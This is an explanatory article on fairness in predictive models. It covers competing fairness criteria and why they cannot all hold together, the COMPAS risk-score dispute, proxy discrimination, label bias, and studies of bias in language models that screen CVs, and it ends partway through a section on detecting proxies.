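# Fairness constraints in predictive models, with proxy flagging and human review as minimum measures

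## What does it mean for a predictive model to be fair?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how predictive models treat different groups of people and what designers can do when that treatment is unequal. A predictive model is a formula that uses patterns in past records to estimate something not yet known about a person, such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will fall ill. Banks use these estimates to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, public agencies to choose which benefit claims to check, and courts to decide whom to hold before trial.

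People define a fair model in several ways. Each definition is reasonable and can be written as a formula, but in most real populations no model can satisfy them all. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the debate to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and showed that they cannot all hold at once. The same problem came back in 2016 in a dispute over a risk score that American courts use, and much of the modern literature dates from then.

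### From inputs to a decision

A predictive model takes facts about a person, called inputs, and returns a number, called a score. A lender's model might use income, existing debts and years in the current job to estimate the probability of default. To build the model's formula, designers give a learning algorithm many past cases with recorded outcomes, called labels, and the algorithm adjusts the formula until the scores closely fit the labels. Labels are imperfect measurements. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show whom the police arrested again.

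A score becomes a decision when someone sets a threshold. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses the body mass index as an example. Weight divided by the square of height is a score, and a doctor who treats any value above 30 as a sign of diabetes risk is using it as a decision rule. The right threshold depends on how serious each of the two kinds of error is. If turning away a good borrower costs a lender as much as lending to a bad one, the best threshold on the true probability of default is one half. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan should set a lower threshold for refusal.

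Fairness concerns how a model's predictions affect people who differ in a protected attribute. This is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, for which the law or ethics forbids adverse treatment. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B, that differ in such a trait. The model flags likely defaulters, and the lender rejects everyone flagged and approves the rest.

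| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and refused | 500 | 200 |
| – would have defaulted (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| – would have repaid (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| Approved | 500 | 800 |
| – will default (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| – will repay (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

"Positive" here means only that the outcome in question, default, is present or predicted. For the applicant it is bad news.

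The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, here default. It is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags, which is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in A and 160 of 200 in B). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good borrowers whom the model flags. It is 20% in group A (100 of 500) but 5% in group B (40 of 800). Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of flags that are correct, which is 80% in both groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here a loan. It is 50% in group A and 80% in group B. Dividing the lower selection rate by the higher gives an adverse impact ratio of 0.625.

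A lender defending this model would point out that four in five of the applicants it flags would default, in both groups, and that it flags the same share of defaulters in each. An applicant in group A who would have repaid could reply, also correctly, that her risk of being wrongly refused was one in five, compared with one in twenty for an equally reliable applicant in group B.

### Four criteria and the moral idea behind each

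In the formulas below, G is a person's group and S is their score. Y is 1 if the person would default and 0 if they would repay. Ŷ is 1 if the model flags them and 0 if it clears them for approval.

**Demographic parity** holds when selection rates are equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 0 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | G = B)

The moral idea is that a person's group should make no difference to their chance of getting a benefit such as a loan, a job or a university place. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, researchers at the Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security, note that the criterion requires only a count of decisions, not a reliable label, and say this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on it. The adverse impact ratio is a relaxed version of the criterion. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help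 and When They Harm* (2026) traces it to the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.625 would be well below this threshold if the hiring rule applied to loans.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by choosing reliable applicants from one group and choosing carelessly from the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. This could happen without malice if the lender had little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever base rates differ. In the lender example, a model that never made a mistake would approve 500 people in group A and 800 in group B, for an adverse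 impact ratio of 0.625. Whether the second point is an objection depends on what one thinks of the difference in base rates. Someone who regards it as a result of past injustice may not want a lender to reproduce it, however accurately.

**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt and his co-authors propose instead, compares only the people who deserve the favourable decision by the label's own standard:

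P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, G = B)

People who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one. In the example they do not: the lender approves 80% of the good borrowers in group A and 95% of those in group B. (Textbooks often describe equal opportunity as equal true positive rates, because they code repayment as the positive outcome. With default as the positive outcome, the same requirement becomes equal false positive rates.)

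**Equalized odds** is stricter and covers defaulters as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds requires both true positive rates and false positive rates to match across groups. The lender's model has matching error rates for defaulters but not for good borrowers. The moral idea is that, since no model can tell every good borrower from every bad one, the resulting mistakes should fall on both groups at the same rate. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" adds an argument from incentives: a lender under this constraint gains nothing by being accurate about the majority only, so it has a reason to collect better data on everybody else. A perfect model always satisfies the criterion. The criterion's weakness is that it treats the recorded outcome as the truth about what each person deserved.

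**Calibration** turns the comparison around. It starts from the score and looks at what happened afterwards:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A score of 30% should go with the same chance of default whichever group the applicant belongs to. The moral idea behind this requirement is that similar evidence should carry similar weight. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score goes with different risks in different groups, whoever reads the scores has a clear incentive to take the group into account. They use a slightly stronger version of the requirement, in which a score of 30% must also correspond to an actual default rate of 30% in each group.

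Equal precision, or predictive parity, is similar to calibration and easily confused with it. The lender's model has equal precision, because 80% of flagged applicants default in either group. But if "flagged" and "not flagged" are treated as a score with two values, the model is not calibrated, because unflagged applicants default at 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Conversely, Chouldechova (2017) notes in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score with many values can have unequal precision at a particular threshold if the two groups' scores are spread differently above it.

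All four criteria compare averages over groups. Individual fairness, which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues introduced in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), compares pairs of people: any two who are similar for the purpose at hand must receive similar treatment. Formally, D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where d measures how different two applicants are with respect to the task, M(x) is the set of probabilities with which applicant x receives each decision, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Decisions have to be partly random for this to work, because a hard threshold gives opposite decisions to near-identical applicants on either side of it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects the idea to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency. Somebody has to define d by stating how similar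 any two applicants are. Dwork's group imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation doing so, and call the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging parts of their scheme.

### Why no model can satisfy them all

The lender's trouble with false positives has nothing to do with careless modelling, as a count of the wrongful refusals shows. Take a group of n applicants with base rate p. It contains pn defaulters, and the model catches TPR × pn of them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pn × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate:

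FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the fourfold gap comes entirely from p/(1 − p), the odds of default, which are one to one in group A and one to four in group B.

Chouldechova used this identity, written with the false negative rate (1 − TPR), to prove that when base rates differ, a model with equal precision across groups cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. All three can be equal only if the base rates are equal or if the model, like a perfect one, makes no false positives, so that the middle factor is zero for every group.

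Otherwise, the lender has to choose which measure to leave unequal. It could keep precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5% as well, but the identity then fixes the true positive rate there at 20%, so the model would flag only 100 of the 500 defaulters instead of 400. Or it could give up equal precision. Flagging another 120 good borrowers in group B would give both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%, but precision in group B would fall to 50%, and few people would call that an improvement. Chouldechova nevertheless thinks it is better to give up equal precision in at least some cases, and a designer can often do so less crudely by setting a separate threshold for each group.

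Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores, before any threshold is set. They consider calibration within each group and two balance conditions, which are the counterparts of equal error rates. The balance conditions require that people who turn out to default have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for people who turn out to repay. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates.

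This follows from a short algebraic argument, which Smola and Smola also use. If a score is calibrated, its average over a group must equal the group's base rate. That average is also a weighted average of u, the mean score among defaulters, and v, the mean score among repayers. Suppose u and v are the same in both of the lender's groups. Then 0.5 = 0.5u + 0.5v for group A, and 0.2 = 0.2u + 0.8v for group B. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, so every defaulter has a score of 100% and every repayer a score of zero. Unless prediction is perfect, one of the conditions must fail. If the lender restored calibration by scoring every flagged applicant at 80%, the rest of group A at 20% and the rest of group B at 5%, repayers' scores would average 32% in group A and about 9% in group B.

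When base rates are equal, the only scheme guaranteed to satisfy all three conditions is to give everybody the same score, which is of no use to a lender, though better schemes may exist for particular data. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that even approximately satisfying the conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They also stress that the theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so a committee of loan officers working from paper files faces the same constraint as an algorithm.

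Demographic parity has a similar limitation. The share of a group that a model flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both groups have the same true and false positive rates, their flag rates differ by (p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR), which is zero only when base rates are equal or when the model flags good and bad borrowers at the same rate. Bargh and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications from young workers, 10% of whom would repay on time, and experienced workers, 33% of whom would. At one setting, the bank preselects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but the preselection is no better than drawing lots. Bargh and colleagues recommend checking for a gap in base rates before relying on demographic parity.

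Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, no useful score short of a perfect one satisfies any two of the three families of criteria (equal selection, equal error rates, equal meaning of the score). They also prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. If the two groups' data differ at all, the groups will differ on some comparison missing from the list, even when base rates are equal. However, their measure counts any difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, which is much broader than what a court or a philosopher would normally call unfair. So although the theorem is a good reason to distrust fairness certificates, it is weak support for the claim that every model wrongs somebody.

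### The COMPAS dispute

The case of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a risk tool that American courts and parole boards consult, drew attention to these results. Northpointe, now called Equivant, made the tool, which remains in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a study from a county jail in New Mexico, describes it as combining 137 questions into risk classes.

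In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica tested COMPAS on people whom Broward County, Florida, had scored in 2013 and 2014. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, kept only the pretrial scores, and matched people to later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, excluded traffic tickets, and treated any score above "low" (5 or more on a ten-point scale) as a flag. They had a full two years of follow-up for 7,214 people.

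| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica read the top two rows and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe rejected the charge outright in its *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the bottom row. It argued that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race. Other critics of the ProPublica article tested COMPAS for calibration and found that it passed.

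Using the same Broward County data, Chouldechova confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated and had predictive parity at cut-offs of 4 and above, but that its error rates were unequal at every cut-off. She also showed that 51% of the Black defendants in the data had a new arrest, against 39% of the white defendants. With those base rates and equal precision, some gap in error rates was unavoidable.

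Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity shows roughly how much of the gap that explains. The difference in the odds of rearrest multiplies the ratio of Black to white defendants' false positive rates by 1.63. The tool's slightly higher precision for Black defendants multiplies it by 0.85. The remaining factor of 1.38 arises because the tool flagged 72% of the Black defendants who reoffended but only 52% of the white ones. The three factors multiply to the observed ratio of 1.9. The difference in true positive rates is also partly a base-rate effect, since a group with higher scores will have a larger share of its members above any fixed cut-off. By Chouldechova's calculation, matching the white false positive rate while holding precision equal would have meant missing around 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

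A few serious cases do not account for the inequality. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge. If a court imposed a penalty on everyone above the cut-off, the difference in average penalty between Black and white defendants who never reoffended would be proportional to the difference in their false positive rates.

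ProPublica's figures are weak evidence of a defect specific to COMPAS, because any imperfect score with equal precision would have shown a similar gap in Broward County. They are good evidence about who is harmed when the score is wrong, which Northpointe's defence does not address. Nathan Srebro, a proponent of equalized odds, made this point in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, ProPublica's follow-up article on four research groups that had independently reached the same impossibility result. He said that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. The article also reports an experiment in which Chouldechova reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often for both races. Their accuracy stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants, so precision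 was no longer equal. Broward County told the reporters that it had made no changes.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute also measured reoffending by new arrests, which miss people who reoffended without being caught. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have offended undetected. If the police catch offenders of one race more often than those of another, the base rates are wrong, and so is every error rate and calibration check that depends on them.

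### Choosing a criterion, and where to apply it

Since the criteria conflict, somebody has to choose among them. According to *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation for the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, the conflict comes from different understandings of fairness and has no mathematical solution. How the model will be used can guide the choice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads only to a second look, because the harm there is being missed. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because each false positive is someone detained who would not have offended. For a clinical score that one physician reads against one threshold, it favours calibration, because an uncalibrated score is of no use to the physician. By the same reasoning, a lender might put equal opportunity first,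 because a wrongful refusal is the harm that an applicant can most fairly complain of. The case for demographic parity is stronger where the label itself is suspect.

The law also constrains the choice. In US law, disparate treatment means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more without sufficient justification. Barocas and colleagues observe that the two doctrines appear to be in tension. For example, separate thresholds for groups A and B might reduce the impact, but the lender would have to look at each applicant's group to apply them.

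Once designers have chosen a criterion, they can act on it at five points. They can change the data, for instance by correcting labels or giving some records more weight. They can remove or alter inputs that carry information about a protected attribute. In training, they can add a fairness constraint, which requires the model to keep a measured difference between groups within a limit while making its error as small as possible. They can adjust the decision rule, usually by moving thresholds. And they can have people review the output. Proxy flagging and human review are often presented as the minimum a designer should do. Proxy flagging identifies inputs, or combinations of inputs, from which someone could partly recover a protected attribute. In human review, a person with the power to change the decision examines the model's output.

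## How does a protected trait reach a model that never sees it?

Deleting a protected attribute from the data, which researchers call blindness or fairness through unawareness, fails to keep it out of a decision for two reasons. First, accuracy alone can reproduce a difference between groups. Even a flawless model would refuse more of the lender's applicants in group A than in group B, without any record of who belonged to which. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that this holds for any sufficiently accurate model whose target is associated with the attribute. Second, the remaining inputs often contain enough information to reconstruct the deleted attribute.

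### One revealing input, or many weak ones

A simple proxy is a single input that reveals the protected attribute. In a city with segregated neighbourhoods, a postcode does this for ethnicity. Weerts's team found a starker case in a widely used research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which records each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. These two categories cover 45% of the people in the data. Other categories reveal little, such as "not in family", which includes 5,870 women and 6,713 men. An average correlation over the whole column would hide how reliably it reveals the sex of husbands and wives.

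A complex proxy is a combination of inputs that look harmless one at a time. Weerts and her co-authors imagine a boys' school that started admitting girls in a particular year. Neither the school's name nor a graduate's age reveals sex, but together they do for everyone old enough to have left before the change. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar pair in German credit records, where everyone who was single and wanted a car loan was a man. They describe an applicant whom a model rates a good risk because of his age, savings, loan duration, loan purpose and marital status. Sex is not among these reasons, but no woman in the data could meet them all.

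More often, no combination of facts reveals the trait with certainty, but weak signals add up. Suppose two groups are equally large, and a lender has ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant, each true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A guess based on one fact would be right 60% of the time. But each true fact multiplies the odds that the applicant belongs to group A by 60/40, or 1.5, and each false one divides them by 1.5. For an applicant with seven true facts and three false ones, the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. With all ten true, the odds are about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%.

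For most applicants, some of the facts are true and others are false, so accuracy over the whole population rises more slowly. Guessing a person's group from the majority of the facts is right for 68% of people with five facts, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. A browsing history can easily supply a hundred. These figures assume that the facts are independent within each group. Two facts that both reflect the same neighbourhood provide less information than two independent ones.

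### What makes a proxy dangerous?

Nearly every input correlates a little with race, sex or age, so a designer who excluded every correlated input would have almost nothing left to predict with. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared researchers' and lawyers' definitions of proxy discrimination and found that they rest on different relationships between the proxy, the protected attribute and the prediction.

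The loosest definition of a proxy is based only on how well it predicts the attribute, which Tschantz calls its capacity. Capacity varies by place. The language a person speaks at home, for example, is a much better sign of immigration once one knows the country. The definition also includes unobjectionable uses. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but a doctor who uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia is not using race in any sense that should trouble a patient. Capacity also doesn't show that a model uses the attribute. A photograph contains enough information to predict skin colour, whether or not a given face-recognition model relies on that information.

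The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz ask instead why the proxy is useful. On their account, which both Tschantz and Weerts's team discuss, an input is a troubling proxy when it predicts the outcome because of its link to the protected attribute. For example, women on average drive more safely than men and make fewer insurance claims. If a car insurer's model has no access to sex or to direct measures of careful driving, it may favor part-time workers because they are more often women. By contrast, vocabulary in a job application may correlate with religious belief because education affects both, but it predicts qualifications through education, not religion. Neither vocabulary in this case nor the sickle-cell test is a troubling proxy by this standard.

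A third approach looks for a causal path. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A proxy is a variable downstream of the protected attribute, such as a name, that people decide should not affect the prediction. A resolving variable is one through which they accept the attribute's influence. Berkeley, for example, admitted women at a lower rate than men overall because women applied to more competitive departments, though women did slightly better within departments. Whether someone sees discrimination there depends on whether they accept choice of department as a resolving variable or think the choice itself reflects unfair pressure. *PopResume* (2026), a dataset for auditing models that screen CVs, uses the same distinction, treating differences that run through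 education and work experience as permissible but not those that run through name and address.

Formally, a prediction R is free of proxy discrimination if, for all values p and p′ of the proxy P,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The term do(P = p) means setting the proxy to p by intervention and letting everything it influences change as well. Suppose that an employer treats degree subject as a proxy for sex, that a computing degree leads on average to two more years of programming experience, and that the hiring model awards three points per year of experience. Deleting degree subject from the inputs would still leave computing graduates six points ahead on average. To remove the subject's influence, the model would have to keep it as an input and deduct six points from computing graduates. Few employers would want that, because most would regard experience as a legitimate reason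 for the difference. Someone therefore has to decide which paths are acceptable before the formula is applied.

Kilbertus and his co-authors prove that no criterion computed from the observed data alone can, in general, determine whether a protected trait influences a prediction in a way that no resolving variable excuses, because different causal graphs can produce identical data. Tschantz adds that the causal definition misses some obvious cases. An employer who wanted to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask every applicant whether they were willing to gather shopping carts, a tactic that Tschantz attributes to Walmart. Good health causes both willingness to gather carts and low medical costs, but neither of these causes the other.

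The shopping carts do count under a fourth account, which requires intent, meaning that somebody chose the input in order to reach a group. "Proxy discrimination" originally meant this in the United States. The classic example is redlining, the refusal of services to neighbourhoods because of their racial composition. Tschantz finds that authors now tend to treat intent as an aggravating factor rather than a requirement. That seems right for machine learning, because an algorithm can pick up a proxy that nobody on the design team has noticed.

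### Where the law draws the line, and a case that divides the accounts

Weerts and colleagues combine capacity and use into a legal test. Direct discrimination in European Union law is the counterpart of disparate treatment in the US. It does not require intent, and an organisation can almost never justify it. It covers decisions based on a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex. A claimant would therefore have to show that the model contains such a criterion and that the criterion significantly influenced a worse result.

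To decide whether a criterion discriminates directly, British judges ask whether everyone it disadvantages has the protected attribute. In one case, a swimming pool gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule disadvantaged only men, so it was sex discrimination, even though most men were unaffected. The EU's Court of Justice goes somewhat further. It has held that a workplace ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief can discriminate directly on grounds of religion, although some people wear such signs for political reasons. Weerts and her co-authors conclude that the courts look for something close to a deterministic link between the criterion and the protected attribute. A statistical link falls under indirect discrimination, which an organisation may defend as proportionate. US law is less settled. In *Proxy Discrimination After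 Students for Fair Admissions*, Fagan (2025) finds no clear legal test for proxies there and suggests that lawmakers develop caps on how much proxy power a model may have.

The accounts disagree about ordinary inputs such as the length of a borrower's credit history. In this example, half the borrowers are under 40 and half are over 40. A short history is found in 80% of the younger borrowers and 20% of the older ones. The table gives default rates in two invented worlds.

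| Share who default | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40, short history | 20% | 18% |
| Under 40, long history | 20% | 12% |
| Over 40, short history | 10% | 18% |
| Over 40, long history | 10% | 12% |
| All borrowers, short history | 18% | 18% |
| All borrowers, long history | 12% | 12% |

In world 1, credit history does not help predict default once age is known, so it is a proxy for age by Prince and Schwarcz's standard. In world 2, it predicts default equally well at any age and age does not improve the prediction, so by the same standard it is not a proxy. Judged by correlation alone, it is a proxy in both worlds. On the causal account, age limits the length of a credit history in both worlds, and whether it counts as a proxy depends on whether the lender may treat a long history as legitimate evidence of reliability. Under the test of Weerts's team, using credit history would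 probably not be direct discrimination in either world, since a fifth of older borrowers also have short histories. There is no intent to discriminate unless the lender chose the input to get rid of young customers.

A lender that has deleted age from its records sees only the last two rows, which are identical. The proxy is still in the model, but the lender can no longer find out what kind of proxy it is. If the lender restored age, it could fit the model with and without it and see whether including age lowers the weight on credit history. Researchers have used this comparison on credit-based insurance scores, though Tschantz warns that it is unreliable when two inputs are about equally informative, because some algorithms divide the weight between them arbitrarily.

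Tschantz concludes that no single definition is correct and that a strict ban on proxies would rule out almost all classification. Prince and Schwarcz's question is still the most useful one for a designer deciding whether to keep an input, because it identifies inputs that contribute only group membership. It doesn't help the younger borrowers of world 2, whom a rule against short histories would refuse four times as often as older ones.

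### When the label is the proxy

A label stands in for what the designer wants to know, and it can carry a protected attribute into a model even when the inputs are unobjectionable. None of the accounts above considers this route. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), gives the example of an employer who defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, a model trained on that label will rank them lower, however well they do the job. The study also describes a British medical school that in the 1980s trained a program on its own past admissions. The program disadvantaged women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors had done.

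The best-known case is commercial software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital with their medical records. At the score that qualified patients automatically for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a calibration check against cost would have found little wrong. The fault was in using cost as the label, because less money was spent on Black patients, who had poorer access to care, than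 on equally ill white patients. Selecting by illness would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 18% to 47%. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a label that combined health with cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a bad label matters compared with other faults in the data. They altered the training data of seven datasets in controlled ways and left the test data unchanged. To create under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. To create label bias, they changed some or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. They scored this model by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member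 of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The last four columns of the table show the gap between the groups' true positive rates. "Positive" here means the outcome that brings a benefit, such as a disease that calls for treatment.

| Data and attribute | Proxy strength | No added fault | Group removed | 20% of labels changed | All labels changed |
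|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Census income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing a group from the training data altogether made little difference in most datasets. Changing the group's labels did far more damage, but mainly where proxies were strong. The clearest example is chest X-rays, from which a model can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly. With the original labels, the model still detected disease about equally well in women and men. But when sick women were falsely labelled as healthy, the model could use the proxies for sex to learn that women are rarely ill. Where proxies are weak, a model cannot limit the effect of false labels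 to one group as easily. In the employment and COMPAS data, the true positive rate of the advantaged group fell as well, which kept the gap small but made the model worse for everybody.

Strong proxies can therefore contribute to harm, but they are not enough to cause it on their own. In the census data, marital status had a large gap before anyone changed the labels, perhaps partly because the original labels and inputs already reflect real differences in income. The test data also keep any errors in the original datasets, so COMPAS's "correct" labels are still records of arrest. Ceccon's team report that with 20% of labels changed, it can be better to leave the disadvantaged group out of training. The average gap shrank in six of the eight comparisons, but in most of those six it shrank by less than the variation between repeated runs. The team also warn against using their findings as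 an excuse to stop collecting data on such groups.

### What a language model can read in a CV

A designer can inspect the columns in a table of inputs. But language models, which now help employers sort applications, process whole documents, and clues to group membership can appear anywhere in the wording.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested whether removing names from CVs hides ethnicity and sex. They wrote 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore, then made 4,000 variants that kept the qualifications but changed the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnicities and one of two sexes. None had a name. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to nearly 1.00, and sex with scores of 0.91 to 0.98. (F1 combines precision with the true positive rate, and 1 is perfect.) Thirty-two human volunteers did about as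 well.

Tan's team then added the clues to the CVs one category at a time. For one model, Gemini 3 Flash, the list of languages alone raised the score for ethnicity from 0.13 to about 0.97, so it was a simple proxy. The proxy for sex was complex: the score was 0.47 with languages only, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. This is roughly what one would expect from combining weak signals.

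The clues also affected decisions. When each variant competed against the neutral CV for the same job, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points across 18 models. CVs that suggested Chinese men tended to rank highest, and those that suggested Indian and Malay candidates lowest. The clues were deliberately stereotyped, so the experiment measures how sensitive the models are to them, not how often real applicants lose out. Some hobbies may also hint at useful skills, but when the CVs differed only in stated language, which no job required, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

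Names and adjectives can also reveal a protected trait. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, gave five older language models 2,484 CVs in twelve versions each, with identical work history, education and skills. Every model estimated average salaries 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, which would remain if the name were removed. Differences by race were less consistent, and Keita and colleagues cite other experiments in which models favoured Black and female candidates.

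A model can infer a person's race from the college named on their CV. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), researchers added one line to anonymised CVs, naming an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. Colleges differ in prestige and location as well as race, so a difference in outcomes would not by itself show which of these the models were responding to. The researchers therefore used separate data to find a pattern in the models' internal activity that represented race, then suppressed it. The bias shrank significantly, which is good evidence that the models were using the college at least partly as a sign of race.

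Dialect can signal race to a model even when a text contains no biographical facts. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models on texts in African American Vernacular English and in standard American English. All 19 gave the African American Vernacular English texts lower average ratings for professional tone, education and hireability, although the hireability gap was statistically significant in only 14. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports larger gaps when a model compares two texts directly than when it judges them separately. Employers can therefore make the bias worse by using a model to rank candidates against one another, which is a common reason for using one.

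## How are dangerous proxies found, and what is done with them?

Methods for finding proxies range from reading through a list of inputs to training a second model to predict the protected attribute from them. The statistical methods need a record, or at least an estimate, of each person's group, which many organisations do not have.

### Expert review and correlation

The simplest test is to have people who know the law and the subject read the list of inputs and pick out the suspicious ones. A rare public account of this practice comes from a review of Upstart, an American company whose machine-learning model approves and prices consumer loans. When two advocacy groups objected to its use of data on applicants' education, Upstart responded by letting the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. The firm's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021)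 reports that many lenders flag or remove inputs that look like close proxies or might damage their reputation. Some do so partly because they run no statistical tests, or run them only on selected inputs.

An expert reviewer will notice that a postcode may be a proxy, but will miss links that nobody has thought of, and cannot check every combination of a thousand inputs. A formal version of expert review has the same weakness. Sonna and Grastien deduce proxies logically from a list of known facts about how inputs relate to one another. They prove that the method finds no proxies if the list does not mention the protected attribute.

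Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. Mutual information measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, including when the relationship does not follow a straight line. Both are easy to compute but average over the whole population. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a country where same-sex couples cannot marry. Nearly all gay people there are recorded as "never married", but straight people appear in every category, so the overall association between marital status and sexual orientation looks modest. They recommend inspecting the full table of counts.

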